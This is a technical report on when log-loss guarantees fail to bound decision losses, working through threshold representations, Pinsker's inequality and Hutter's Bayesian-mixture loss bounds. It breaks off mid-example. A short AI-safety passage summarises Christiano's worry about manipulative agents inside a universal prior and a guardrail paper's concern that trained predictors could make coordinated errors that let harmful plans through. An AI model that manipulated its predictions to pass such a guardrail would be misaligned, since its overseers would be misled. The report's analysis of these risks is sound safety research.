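# When guarantees proven for log loss fail to carry over to decision losses

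## Log loss, decision loss and what a guarantee says

A probabilistic forecast gives each possible outcome a probability, such as 14% for rain tomorrow and 86% for a dry day. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers usually score forecasts by log loss, a penalty that depends only on the probability the forecast gave to what then happened. Someone who uses a forecast to decide whether to carry an umbrella or grant a loan incurs a decision loss, which depends on both the action and the outcome. Learning theory offers many guarantees about log loss and related measures of forecast quality. Whether such a guarantee also limits decision loss depends on assumptions that are easy to leave unstated.

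This question has come up separately in several fields. *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (2026) notes that earlier work on forecasting mostly relied on statistical criteria, while a growing literature studies how useful forecasts are to the people who act on them. The question also comes up in AI safety, where some proposals treat a system's good predictions as grounds for concluding that it will be safe to rely on.

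### Scoring a forecast

The log loss of a forecast is −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. The loss is measured in nats with the natural logarithm and in bits with base 2, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. Machine-learning papers often call it cross-entropy. If a forecaster gives rain a probability of 11%, the log loss is 2.21 nats if it rains and 0.12 nats if it stays dry. If the forecaster gives rain 0% and it rains, the loss is infinite. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) excludes the logarithmic rule for this reason, since its results need bounded or smoothly varying losses.

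Now suppose rain has true probability p and the forecast is q. The expected log loss is

p ln(1/q) + (1 − p) ln(1/(1 − q)).

This is lowest when q equals p. Even then it is usually above zero, because the weather itself is uncertain, and no forecaster can avoid that part. The expected extra loss from saying q when the truth is p is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

KL(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

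A loss on forecasts is proper if reporting the true probability minimises its expected value, and strictly proper if only the true probability does so. Log loss and the Brier score, which is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, are both strictly proper. *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) links log loss to KL divergence for outcomes of any kind.

Many theorems use log loss partly because it is convenient. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that practitioners train on log loss and squared error largely because both are differentiable. Log loss is also easy to total over time, because a forecaster's daily losses sum to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole sequence of outcomes.

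*The fundamental nature of the log loss function* (Vovk, 2015) shows that an algorithm that is optimal for a given data sequence under log loss is also optimal for it under any computable proper loss that is mixable. A loss is mixable if its curvature lets a learner merge several forecasters' predictions and incur at most a small, fixed amount of loss beyond that of the best forecaster. The converse fails, since an algorithm can be optimal under the Brier score but not under log loss. Vovk's result does not cover a choice between two actions, such as whether to take an umbrella, because the loss from such a choice is not mixable.

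Another common standard is calibration, which requires the outcome to occur in a fraction p of the cases given forecast p. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of rain falling on 20% of the days with a 20% forecast.

### Scoring a decision

Decision loss is the cost of an action given the outcome, as set by the person or system that acts. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, illustrates it with a choice between an umbrella and sunglasses, on a scale where the worst case costs 1:

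| | Sun | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Sunglasses | 0 | 1 |

Carrying an umbrella has a positive loss even in the rain, when it is the right choice, because a rainy day is worse than a sunny one with or without an umbrella.

If the probability of rain is p, the umbrella has expected loss 0.1(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.1 + 0.2p, and sunglasses have expected loss p. The best response to a forecast is the action with the lowest expected loss, assuming the forecast is correct. The two actions tie when p = 0.1 + 0.2p, so the decision threshold is p = 0.125. The best response is sunglasses below this threshold and the umbrella above it.

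The same threshold can be calculated from the two possible mistakes. Carrying an umbrella in the sun has a loss 0.1 higher than wearing sunglasses, and wearing sunglasses in the rain has a loss 0.7 higher than carrying an umbrella, so the threshold is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7). Flores and colleagues rescale these two extra losses to sum to one, so that a false alarm has loss c and a miss has loss 1 − c. The best threshold for a calibrated forecaster is then c.

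A forecaster might give rain a probability of 0.11 on a day when the true probability is 0.14, and 0.5 on a day when it is 0.6.

| Forecast | Truth | Excess log loss (nats) | Action taken | Best action | Excess decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.0043 | Sunglasses | Umbrella | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.020 | Umbrella | Umbrella | 0 |

On the day with the 0.11 forecast, the expected log loss is 0.4092 nats, only 0.0042 above the minimum of 0.4050. But 0.11 and 0.14 lie on opposite sides of the 0.125 threshold, so the user wears sunglasses, with an expected decision loss of 0.14, when the umbrella would have given 0.128. On the other day, the log-loss error is almost five times as large but doesn't change the decision, because the user takes an umbrella at either 0.5 or 0.6.

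The ranking reverses because log loss does not depend on this user's threshold. It in effect averages over all possible thresholds, as Flores and colleagues explain, but the user has only one. Some inequalities use excess log loss to give an upper bound on excess decision loss, but they must hold for the worst possible threshold.

The harm disappears if the umbrella's two losses are swapped. The table in an earlier paper, *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction*, has them this way round, with 0.3 in sun and 0.1 in rain, which moves the threshold to 0.25. The forecaster who says 0.11 instead of 0.14 makes the same error and incurs the same log loss as before, but the user now does the right thing on both days. The forecast alone therefore doesn't determine whether the error is harmful.

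### Excess loss, regret and the class of hypotheses

Grading those two forecasts required knowing the true probability. Computing excess loss always requires this, because excess loss is a forecast's expected loss minus that of someone who knows the true probabilities. For log loss, this difference is the KL divergence. For decision loss, it is the expected loss from the best response to the forecast minus the expected loss from the best response to the truth, both computed under the true probabilities.

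Regret is a learner's total loss minus that of the best member of a stated comparison class on the same data. The class might be ten weather services, or all forecasters who give the same number every day. A learner can have no regret and still predict badly if every member of the class predicts badly, and its regret is negative if it beats them all. Papers use the word differently, so two theorems about regret may not bound the same quantity. *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* uses "score regret" for what this report calls excess loss, and Flores and colleagues use "regret" for the loss above that of a predictor who is never wrong.

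What the learner's hypotheses include determines which of the two a theorem can control. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) distinguishes realizable problems, where the hypotheses are models and one of them generates the data, from non-realizable (or misspecified) problems, where the hypotheses are only predictors to compare the learner with.

Hutter's guarantee is of the realizable kind. The forecaster is a Bayesian mixture, which averages many hypotheses, each weighted by its prior and its past success. If the true hypothesis has prior weight w, the mixture gives any sequence of outcomes at least w times the probability that the true hypothesis gives it. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total log loss can exceed that of the true hypothesis by at most ln(1/w), however long the sequence. If w is 0.001, the total expected excess is at most 6.9 nats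 over the whole future. That is a strong bound on log loss, but it would still allow about 1,600 days of forecasting 0.11 when the true probability is 0.14.

When the truth lies outside the class, the natural guarantee is about regret. Vituri and Feder (2026), in *Misspecified Universal Learning*, put the cases into a single framework. Let P be the distribution that generates the data, Q the learner's forecasts, and P* the hypothesis in the class with the smallest KL divergence from P. Expected regret against P* is

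KL(P‖Q) − KL(P‖P*).

The learner's excess log loss equals its regret plus KL(P‖P*), the excess loss of the best available hypothesis. In a realizable problem, the best hypothesis is the truth, so the KL term is zero and a bound on regret is also a bound on excess loss. In a misspecified problem, the KL term remains however well the learner does. Other theorems hold for any sequence of outcomes, with no assumption about what produced it. Excess loss is then undefined because there is no true probability to measure it from, and the bound is on regret alone. Calibration guarantees need neither the true probabilities nor a comparison class, since they compare the forecasts with the frequencies that followed.

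The umbrella example shows how far apart regret and excess loss can be. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.14 every day, and the learner considers only two hypotheses: that it is always 0.11, and that it is always 0.5. A Bayesian mixture that gives them equal prior weight has a total log-loss regret of at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. It soon settles on 0.11, which has an excess log loss of 0.0043 nats a day, against 0.29 for the other hypothesis. From then on it always recommends sunglasses, and its excess decision loss grows by 0.012 a day. The hypothesis it rejected would have recommended the umbrella, with no excess decision loss. The regret bound holds throughout, but it compares the learner with the hypothesis that has the lower log loss, which here leads to worse decisions.

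### The argument from predictive accuracy

These distinctions matter most for a four-premise argument that if a system predicts well, someone who takes the best response to its forecasts will act well.

1. The forecasts have low log loss.
2. The bound on that loss covers the cases that matter.
3. The decision loss is bounded, so that no single decision can cost more than some fixed amount.
4. The decisions do not change which cases arise.
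5. Therefore the decisions are good, in the sense that they cost little more than those of someone who knows the true probabilities.

In Hutter's setting, all four premises hold by assumption, and a version of the conclusion is a theorem. The true process is one of the hypotheses, the bound covers every round, every loss lies between 0 and 1, and decisions don't affect the outcomes being predicted. It is still an open question whether these premises describe the systems people would like to trust.

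A low average log loss doesn't show how much better a forecaster could have done, so the quantity that matters is the excess over the loss of a better-informed forecaster. In a desert where it rains on one day in a hundred, a forecaster who says 1% every morning averages 0.056 nats, while even a perfect forecaster incurs an expected 0.405 nats on a day with a 14% chance of rain. Yet if a better-informed meteorologist could see each desert storm coming, all of that 0.056 would be excess.

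Guarantees differ most in what they assume about coverage. Standard statistical results assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the training data. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) derives a bound for Bayesian learning on neural networks that requires no assumption about how the inputs were generated. The total expected error, in bits, stays below the length of the shortest program that generates the data. This bound applies more widely than the standard results, but it limits only the running total of error over the data the learner sees. It does not cover cases outside that data, and the total cannot be used to tell which cases the error came from.

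Hutter rescales all losses to lie between 0 and 1, which any bounded loss permits, but the rescaled values don't show how much harm is at stake. An excess of 0.012 is trivial if 1 stands for wet clothes and serious if 1 stands for a flooded town. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) makes a related criticism of learning theory, that most algorithms with formal regret guarantees assume the learner can recover from every mistake. In the paper's formulation, the payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the learner tries to maximise the product of these chances. A single payoff near zero therefore brings the whole product near zero, whereas it would have little effect on a sum over many rounds.

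Hutter assumes that decisions do not affect the cases being predicted. He says this assumption keeps his analysis within passive prediction, and that actions which influence their environment belong to a different theory. Weather fits the assumption unusually well, because acting on a forecast does not change the weather. A bank's loan decisions, however, determine which of its forecasts can be scored, because the bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

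People also hold a looser form of the argument, the intuition that a system that reasons correctly about evidence cannot lead its user astray. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* starts from that intuition. It discusses the universal distribution, a Bayesian mixture over computer programs, and AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's worry that some of those programs contain agents who would manipulate the predictions. The essay describes partly giving up an earlier view that a predictor that reasons correctly should not be inappropriately vulnerable to such an attack.

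Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a much more explicit version in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their system learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior over statements in ordinary language, meaning the probabilities a Bayesian reasoner would assign to those statements after seeing the training data. A guardrail withholds an answer if, by the system's own forecasts, releasing it would raise the odds of harm too far above those of staying silent. This limit is a decision threshold, like the umbrella's 0.125. As a baseline, they argue that the forecasts equal the posterior at the exact minimum of the training loss, so the deployed system is safe if the guardrail would be adequate with the posterior's own forecasts.

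Bengio and colleagues state most of the premises above as requirements. The hypothesis class must contain at least one correct causal model, which makes the problem realizable. For accuracy over the cases that matter, they assume that the forecasts converge to the posterior across the queries that arise in deployment. They grant that after any finite amount of training, the system may be overconfident on rare queries. They require the system to treat its released predictions as interventions and forecast their effects, rather than assuming that the predictions leave the world unchanged.

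Unlike the baseline, the paper's main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a system whose errors are coordinated across many queries in a way that lets a harmful plan through. The paper argues that such systems are rare at every level of training loss. The benchmark throughout is the posterior, not the true probabilities. The paper does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, which come from too little data or computing power.

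## From one forecast to one decision

As the umbrella example showed, the smaller of two log-loss errors can be the one that changes a decision. For a single yes-or-no event, excess log loss exactly equals a weighted total of the excess decision losses of users at every possible threshold. This total limits any one user's excess decision loss, but the limit falls only with the square root of the excess log loss.

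### Log loss as a total over thresholds

Suppose the event has true probability p and the forecast is q. On the scale that Flores and colleagues use, a false alarm has a loss of c and a miss has a loss of 1 − c. Acting then has an expected loss of c(1 − p), and not acting has an expected loss of (1 − c)p. These differ by c − p, so the wrong action has an expected loss |p − c| higher than the right one. Acting is better when p is above the threshold c, but the user acts when q is above c, so the user takes the wrong action only if c lies between p and q. The excess decision loss is therefore |p − c| for thresholds between p and q, and zero for all others.

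In the umbrella example, the threshold is 0.015 away from the true probability and the losses from the two mistakes sum to 0.8 instead of 1, so the excess is 0.8 × 0.015 = 0.012, as before. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) identifies the threshold c with the cost-loss ratio of a classical decision model, which is the cost of protecting against an event divided by the loss it would prevent. A farmer who can spend £1,000 on frost protection to save a crop worth £20,000 has a threshold of 5%.

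Now let the forecast start at the truth and move away from it. Differentiating the formula for KL(p‖q) shows that expected log loss grows at the rate |q − p|/(q(1 − q)). At each point the forecast is crossing the threshold of the user with c = q, whose excess decision loss is |p − q|. So each small step adds the excess loss of the users whose thresholds the forecast has just crossed, multiplied by 1/(c(1 − c)). Adding up the steps gives

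KL(p‖q) = ∫ |p − c| / (c(1 − c)) dc, over all thresholds c between p and q.

With a true probability of 0.6 and a forecast of 0.5, the excess decision loss plotted against the threshold forms a triangle of area 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.6. The weight stays close to 4 over that range, and multiplying it by the area gives the 0.020 nats in the earlier table.

Shuford, Albert and Massengill published a representation of this kind in 1966, and Schervish generalised it in 1989. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that, under mild technical conditions, every proper loss is a mixture of threshold losses with a non-negative weight on each threshold. Choosing a proper loss therefore amounts to choosing how much each threshold counts. If the weight is positive almost everywhere, the loss is strictly proper. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) shows that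 the weight is minus the second derivative of the lowest achievable expected loss, taken as a function of the true probability. The weight at threshold c is 1/(c(1 − c)) for log loss and 2, whatever the threshold, for the Brier score.

Log loss gives by far the most weight to extreme thresholds. The weight is 4 at c = 0.5 and about 101 at c = 0.01, where a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm. Flores and colleagues show that the weight is uniform on the log-odds scale, so cost ratios between 1:1 and 10:1 carry the same total weight as those between 10:1 and 100:1, or between 100:1 and 1,000:1. Because cost ratios have no upper limit, the total weight is infinite.

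An error of one percentage point therefore matters far more near 0% or 100% than in the middle. Forecasting 1% when the truth is 2% raises expected log loss by 0.0039 nats, about twenty times as much as forecasting 50% when the truth is 51%. A zero forecast can have infinite log loss even though no single user can lose more than p by relying on it, because log loss adds up the losses of many users and gives more and more weight to those with thresholds close to zero.

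Whether this emphasis is useful depends on who uses the forecast. Flores and colleagues point out that it makes log loss sensitive to rare but serious mistakes, which may suit an evaluator who worries about them. They also discuss Assel and colleagues' 2017 objection that the Brier score averages over cost ratios no clinician would consider plausible. The objection is stronger for log loss, which puts a larger share of its weight on extreme cost ratios.

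Much of a forecast's excess log loss may thus come from thresholds that a given user does not have. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) compares formulas for combining two reports about the same question. Given reports of 0.3 and 0.8, averaging returns 0.55, while a formula meant for independent events returns 0.86. If 0.55 is correct, the forecast of 0.86 has an excess log loss of 0.28 nats, but someone with a threshold of 0.5 makes the same decision with either forecast.

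### The square-root bound

A user with one fixed threshold needs a bound that holds wherever that threshold happens to be. The product c(1 − c) is never more than 1/4, so the weight in the integral is never less than 4. Replacing the weight by 4 leaves the area of a triangle:

KL(p‖q) ≥ 4 × (p − q)²/2 = 2(p − q)².

This is Pinsker's inequality for a yes-or-no event. A user's excess decision loss is at most |p − q|, because a threshold that causes a mistake lies between p and q. Hence

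excess decision loss ≤ √(excess log loss / 2).

The formula assumes that the losses from a false alarm and a miss sum to 1. If each loss can be anything from 0 to 1, the two can sum to 2, and the limit doubles to √(2 × excess log loss). The general form of Pinsker's inequality gives the same limit for any number of outcomes and actions.

The 0.5 forecast for an event with probability 0.6 can lead to a decision loss close to the bound. Its excess log loss is 0.0201 nats, so its excess decision loss is at most 0.1003. A user with a threshold of 0.501 should act but, given this forecast, does not, and loses 0.099. This loss approaches 0.10 as the threshold falls toward 0.5.

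Because of the square root, the guaranteed decision loss shrinks more slowly than the excess log loss as forecasts improve. Cutting the guaranteed decision loss tenfold, from 0.10 to 0.01, requires cutting the excess log loss a hundredfold, from 0.02 nats to 0.0002. Near a probability of one half, an error of size h adds about 2h² to log loss but can add h to decision loss, so the ratio of decision loss to log loss can grow without limit as h shrinks.

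Averaging over users with different thresholds removes the square root from the bound. If the thresholds are spread smoothly, a small forecast error affects only the few users whose thresholds are close to the true probability, and integrating over the thresholds gives a bound proportional to excess log loss. The table shows how the constant of proportionality grows as the thresholds bunch together, again for a true probability of 0.6 and a forecast of 0.5.

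| Users' thresholds | Average excess decision loss | Multiple of excess log loss that is always enough |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| Spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| All just above 0.5 | Almost 0.10 | None |

Sharma (2026), in *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds*, proves the point in the last row for any proper loss whose weight is bounded near the threshold. If the true probability is h below the threshold and the forecast is h above it, the decision loss is h. If the weight nearby is at most M, the excess proper loss is at most 2Mh², so the decision loss is at least 1/(2Mh) times that excess. This factor grows without limit as h shrinks, so no constant multiple of the excess proper loss bounds the decision loss for every h. Sharma therefore assumes smoothly spread thresholds when designing training losses for users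 whose thresholds are uncertain.

### What the universality of log loss covers

Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, prove that for a whole family of losses, the excess loss is at most a constant multiple of the excess log loss, with no square root. They call log loss universal because a forecaster who does not know which of these losses will matter can minimise log loss and obtain a guarantee for all of them.

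The theorem covers losses on yes-or-no forecasts that meet these conditions:

- The loss is strictly proper.
- A forecast that gives probability 1 to what happens costs nothing, and mistakes about events that cannot happen add nothing to the expected loss.
- For each outcome, the loss is a convex function of the forecast.
- For each outcome, the loss has three continuous derivatives.

For any such loss, the excess is at most C times the excess log loss, for any C greater than half the loss's weight at c = 1/2. The Brier score has weight 2 there, so its excess is at most the excess log loss. Pinsker's inequality halves this bound.

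The proof relies mainly on convexity, which limits how fast the weight can grow towards the ends of the scale. The weight at c is at most 1/(2c) times the weight at one half when c is below one half, and at most 1/(2(1 − c)) times it when c is above. Both factors are less than 1/(2c(1 − c)). A suitable multiple of the log-loss weight is therefore at least as large as the other loss's weight at every threshold, and integrating over thresholds gives the same inequality for the totals. The bound can fail without convexity, as it does for the boosting loss, which some classification algorithms minimise. Its weight is 1/(c(1 − c)) raised to the power 3/2, which grows faster than the log-loss weight near 0 and 1, so no constant multiple of the log-loss weight bounds it.

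The loss from a decision with one fixed threshold fails the conditions in a different way. All of its weight is in an infinitely tall spike at the user's threshold, which no multiple of a finite curve can cover. The loss jumps at the threshold, so it is not smooth, and it is flat everywhere else, so it is not strictly proper.

For the loss that counts wrong calls, Painsky and Wornell rely on an earlier inequality by Zhang, in which KL divergence bounds the square of the excess loss. Their shorter conference paper, *On the Universality of the Logistic Loss Function* (2018), gives a constant of 1 for this loss, which would mean that KL divergence bounds the excess itself. That cannot be right, because if the truth is 0.6 and the forecast is just under 0.5, the excess is 0.2 wrong calls per forecast, about ten times the KL divergence.

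Painsky and Wornell also tried their advice on 33,134 Australian rain forecasts. In several cases the forecast probability of rain was zero and it rained, so the total log loss was infinite. They applied a simple logistic correction, fitted to earlier data, to each forecast.

| | Log loss | Brier score | Share of wrong calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | Infinite | 0.0676 | 8.98% |
| Corrected forecasts | 0.234 | 0.0675 | 9.01% |

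A forecast of at least 35% counted as a call of "rain". The correction removed an infinite log loss and left the decisions almost exactly as good as before, which fits the explanation of where the infinite loss came from. However, the share of wrong calls is a weak test. It rained in about 9% of cases, so someone who never predicted rain would have been wrong about as often.

### Whether another training loss could do better

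*Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order* (Bao and Takatsu, 2024) shows that switching from log loss to another proper loss in a broad class cannot improve on the square-root rate, at least when bounding the distance between the forecast and the true probabilities. The paper considers upper bounds on this distance that depend on the excess loss. Such a bound can go to zero with the excess loss if and only if the loss is strictly proper.

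A proper loss has its lowest expected value when the forecast equals the true probability, and a smooth curve is flat at its lowest point, so an error of size h raises the expected loss by an amount of order h². A designer can put more weight on some thresholds to increase the loss from errors there, but the weight can't be infinite everywhere. Where it has a finite value w, a small error h adds only about wh²/2.

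Bao and Takatsu make this precise, for any number of outcomes, with a measure of curvature called the modulus of convexity. They take two sets of true probabilities a distance r apart and compare the lowest achievable expected loss at their midpoint with the average of its values at the two ends. The modulus at r is the smallest possible gap between the two. The modulus at the distance between forecast and truth is at most half the excess loss, so if the modulus shrank more slowly than r², the bound on that distance would shrink faster than the square root of the excess loss. Their theorem rules this out if the loss has a minimum amount of curvature everywhere, or if the ratio of the modulus to r² varies continuously for small r and approaches a limit as r goes to zero. Log loss has the required curvature and achieves the square-root order, so switching to another loss in the class can improve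 the constant but not the exponent.

The theorem concerns errors in probabilities, which matter to users with any threshold. Someone who knows the threshold in advance can avoid its limit by training on the decision loss or by adding that loss to log loss. The excess decision loss is then at most a fixed multiple of the excess training loss. Bao and Takatsu also note that more direct bounds exist for the number of wrong classifications, even for some losses that are not strictly proper. But a threshold loss is hard to train on with gradient-based methods, because it is flat apart from its jump and so gives them no direction to improve. The direct guarantee also covers only the chosen threshold.

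### Faster rates when the best achievable loss is small

Pinsker's inequality replaces the log-loss weight with its minimum of 4, which makes the resulting bound on forecast error very loose when events are rare. For example, a forecast of 1% for an event with probability 2% has an excess log loss of 0.0039 nats. Given only that figure, Pinsker's inequality bounds the error at 0.044, more than four times the actual error of 0.010.

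Foster and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient First-Order Contextual Bandits*, use a sharper inequality based on the triangular discrimination, which divides the squared error by the sum of the two probabilities:

(p − q)²/(p + q) ≤ 2 KL(p‖q).

Rearranging gives |p − q| ≤ √(2(p + q) × KL(p‖q)), which allows an error of only 0.015 in the example. If the true probability p is zero, then p + q = q and the inequality reduces to q ≤ 2 KL(p‖q), with no square root.

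To turn this into a statement about decisions, Foster and Krishnamurthy consider a learner that forecasts the expected loss of each available action, on a scale from 0 to 1, and takes the action with the lowest forecast. Let L* be the average loss of someone who always picks the truly best action. The proof writes each forecast error as the product of √(p + q) and |p − q|/√(p + q), where p and q are now the true and forecast losses of an action, and applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the average. The first factor is small when the losses involved are small, and the triangular discrimination controls the other. The result is

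excess decision loss ≤ 8√(L* × Δ) + 17Δ,

where Δ is the triangular discrimination, summed over actions and averaged over cases. Since Δ is at most twice the excess log loss, summed and averaged in the same way, a problem with L* = 0 has an excess decision loss of at most 34 times the excess log loss.

The constants are large. Pinsker's inequality gives a limit of √ε in the same setting, where ε is the summed excess log loss. Even with L* = 0, the limit of 34ε is lower only when ε is below about 0.0009 nats. The condition on L* is also demanding, because it requires the best action itself to have a small expected loss. The umbrella problem does not meet it on a day with a 14% chance of rain, when the right choice has an expected loss of 0.128.

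In a realizable problem with a finite set of hypotheses, the excess log loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. The square-root bound then gives an excess decision loss of order 1/√n. If L* is of order 1/n or less, Foster and Krishnamurthy obtain a faster rate of order 1/n.

They also prove that fitting the same hypotheses by least squares can miss this faster rate. Their counterexample has a rare type of case, which appears about once in a sample of n, and a common type, in which the best action has an expected loss of order 1/n. A false hypothesis fits the one rare case better than the truth does, but it puts the best action's loss in the common cases at about 1/(4√n), which is far too high. Once squared, that error adds only about 1/16 to the total over all n cases. This is less than the 1/4 gained on the rare case, so least squares selects the false hypothesis,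 and the learner then takes the wrong action in nearly every case. Under log loss, overestimating a probability close to zero adds roughly the size of the error to the loss, instead of its square. The false hypothesis would therefore add about √n/4 nats on the common cases and save only ln 2 on the rare one, so a learner minimising log loss would reject it.

Foster and Krishnamurthy tested the idea on more than 500 datasets, in a harder setting where the learner sees only the loss of the action it took. They compared log-loss and squared-error versions of an existing algorithm, with settings tuned for each dataset. The number of datasets on which the log-loss version did significantly better exceeded the number on which it did worse by 55. The log-loss version also used a logistic model instead of a linear one, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss. A new rule for choosing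 actions, designed for problems with small losses, did better than the log-loss version on 14 datasets and worse on 3. On 12 of those 14, the best achievable loss was at most 0.2.

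## From a sequence of forecasts to a sequence of decisions

Someone who acts on a forecast every day could apply the square-root bound to each decision and add up the results. If every loss lies between 0 and 1, the excess decision loss in one round is at most √(2d), where d is that round's excess log loss. Over n rounds with a total excess log loss of D, these bounds add up to at most √(2nD), which keeps growing with n even if D does not. Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, credits Merhav and Feder with this bound and proves another that does not depend on the number of rounds. For a Bayesian mixture in a realizable problem, D never exceeds a fixed limit, so Hutter's bound keeps the user's total excess decision loss finite whenever someone who knows the true probabilities would have a finite total loss.

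### Why the total log loss stays finite

As noted earlier, a Bayesian mixture gives every sequence at least w times the probability that the true hypothesis gives it, where w is the true hypothesis's prior weight. Its total log loss therefore exceeds that of the true hypothesis by at most ln(1/w). The mixture's forecast for the next outcome is its probability for the past followed by that outcome, divided by its probability for the past alone. The product of these forecasts over a sequence is the mixture's probability for the whole sequence, so the extra log loss is a sum with one term per round. Averaged over sequences drawn from the true hypothesis, each term becomes an expected KL divergence between the true probabilities and the mixture's forecast.

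The total of these expected divergences is D, so D ≤ ln(1/w) however many rounds there are.

Ray Solomonoff proposed Solomonoff induction in 1964. It applies this idea to all computable hypotheses, those whose probabilities a program can calculate. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes a version in which a universal computer, one that can run any program, reads a series of coin flips as its program. The prior probability of a sequence is the chance that the computer's output begins with it. A particular program of k bits comes up with probability 2^−k, so shorter programs get more weight. If the shortest program for the true probabilities has K bits, they have a weight of about 2^−K, and D is at most K ln 2 plus a constant that depends on the computer.

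If we ignore the constant, a truth with a 100-bit program has a weight of about 2^−100, or 8 × 10^−31. The total excess log loss is at most the negative natural logarithm of this weight, which is only 69.3 nats. But a 100-bit program is very short, about twelve characters of text. A truth that needs a one-megabyte program has a weight of about 2^−8,000,000, which raises the limit to 5.5 million nats.

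### Counting errors when the truth is deterministic

The guarantee is easiest to see when the true hypothesis fixes every outcome in advance, like the rule behind a number puzzle. The mixture's probability for the observed sequence starts at 1, and each round multiplies it by the probability the mixture forecast for that round's outcome. The product never falls below w, the prior weight of the true hypothesis, because that hypothesis gives the observed sequence a probability of 1.

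Suppose the user always guesses the outcome with the highest forecast probability. When the guess is wrong, the actual outcome had a probability of at most one half, so the running product at least halves. After m errors the product is at most 2^−m. Since it is also at least w,

number of errors ≤ log₂(1/w).

With w = 2^−100, the user makes at most 100 errors over the whole future.

In general, no predictor can beat this limit. Hutter considers a class of 2^n sequences, one starting with each possible pattern of n bits. With n = 100 and equal weights, each sequence has weight 2^−100. Any deterministic predictor will get all of the first 100 bits wrong on one of these sequences.

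Guessing the likelier of two outcomes amounts to using a threshold of one half, but some decisions depend on much smaller probabilities. Suppose that in k rounds the mixture gives a total probability of at least c to outcomes that do not happen. Each of these rounds multiplies the running product by at most 1 − c, so (1 − c)^k must be at least w. Taking logarithms gives

k ≤ ln(1/w) / (−ln(1 − c)).

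For w = 2^−100, the limits are:

| Probability given to wrong outcomes | Largest possible number of rounds |
|---|---|
| At least 50% | 100 |
| At least 10% | 657 |
| At least 1% | 6,896 |
| At least 0.1% | 69,280 |

Someone who takes precautions whenever the forecast chance of a flood reaches 1% might therefore take them about 6,900 times in a world where the true rule never produces a flood. If each false alarm incurs a loss of 0.01, the total loss is about 69. Hutter proves a closely related result in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007). Because 1 − p is never more than −ln p, the probabilities that the mixture assigns to wrong outcomes sum to at most ln(1/w), or 69.3 here, over the whole future.

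Small errors can persist much longer if the truth is random. By Pinsker's inequality, an error of one percentage point in the probability of a yes-or-no event adds at least 0.0002 nats of expected log loss. A total of 69.3 nats therefore allows such errors in at most about 347,000 rounds in expectation, roughly fifty times as many as in the deterministic case.

### Hutter's loss bound

For a truth of either kind, let L be the total expected decision loss of an informed user, who knows the true probabilities and takes the best response to them. Suppose every loss lies between 0 and 1. Hutter proves that a user who takes the best response to the mixture's forecasts has an expected excess loss of at most

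D + √(4LD + D²) ≤ 2D + 2√(LD).

The result holds for any finite number of outcomes and any losses within their limits. With w = 2^−100 and L = 1,000, the simpler expression on the right gives a bound of about 665, and the sharper one gives about 600. Over a million rounds, the older bound of √(2nD) is about 11,800. If the informed user loses nothing, the mixture's user loses at most 2D, or 139.

The proof compares the two users one round at a time. For any positive number A, Hutter shows that

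mixture user's loss ≤ (1 + A) × informed user's loss + (2 + 1/A) × d,

where both losses are expected losses in that round and d is the round's KL divergence. This inequality has no square root, so it adds up over rounds without bringing in n. The total excess is at most AL + (2 + 1/A)D, and the value of A that makes this smallest is √(D/L). In the example A is about 0.26, and the three parts of the bound are 263, 263 and 139.

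The remaining square root is of L, which can grow no faster than the number of rounds, so the average excess per round shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. When L goes to infinity, the ratio of the two users' losses tends to 1. These results concern expectations, but Hutter also reports a bound on unlucky runs. The bound uses the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of the gap between the forecast and the true probabilities. The chance that the total of this distance exceeds ln(1/w) by 20 is less than one in 20,000.

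Hutter applies the bound to a betting game. In each round, a dealer rolls one of two dice, choosing between them by a hidden rule that might depend on the digits of π. One die has two black and four white faces, and the other has four black and two white. A bet on the colour costs $3, and a correct bet returns $5. Someone who knew the rule would win two bets in three and make an average of 33 cents a round. If a 100-bit program describes the rule and the dice, a gambler who uses the mixture has a positive expected total profit after at most about 22,900 rounds. This number is large because the average profit of 33 cents is small compared with the $2 gain or $3 loss on each bet.

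### Why the bound is tight

Hutter also constructs a case that reaches the sharper form of the bound almost exactly. In it, 10,000 coins are each tossed once, and each has a 55% chance of landing on the side it favours. Each hypothesis specifies which side every coin favours, so there are 2^10,000 hypotheses, all with equal weight. Earlier tosses give no information about later coins, so the mixture's forecast is always 50%. Someone using that forecast has no reason to prefer either side and might call heads every time, even if all the coins favour tails.

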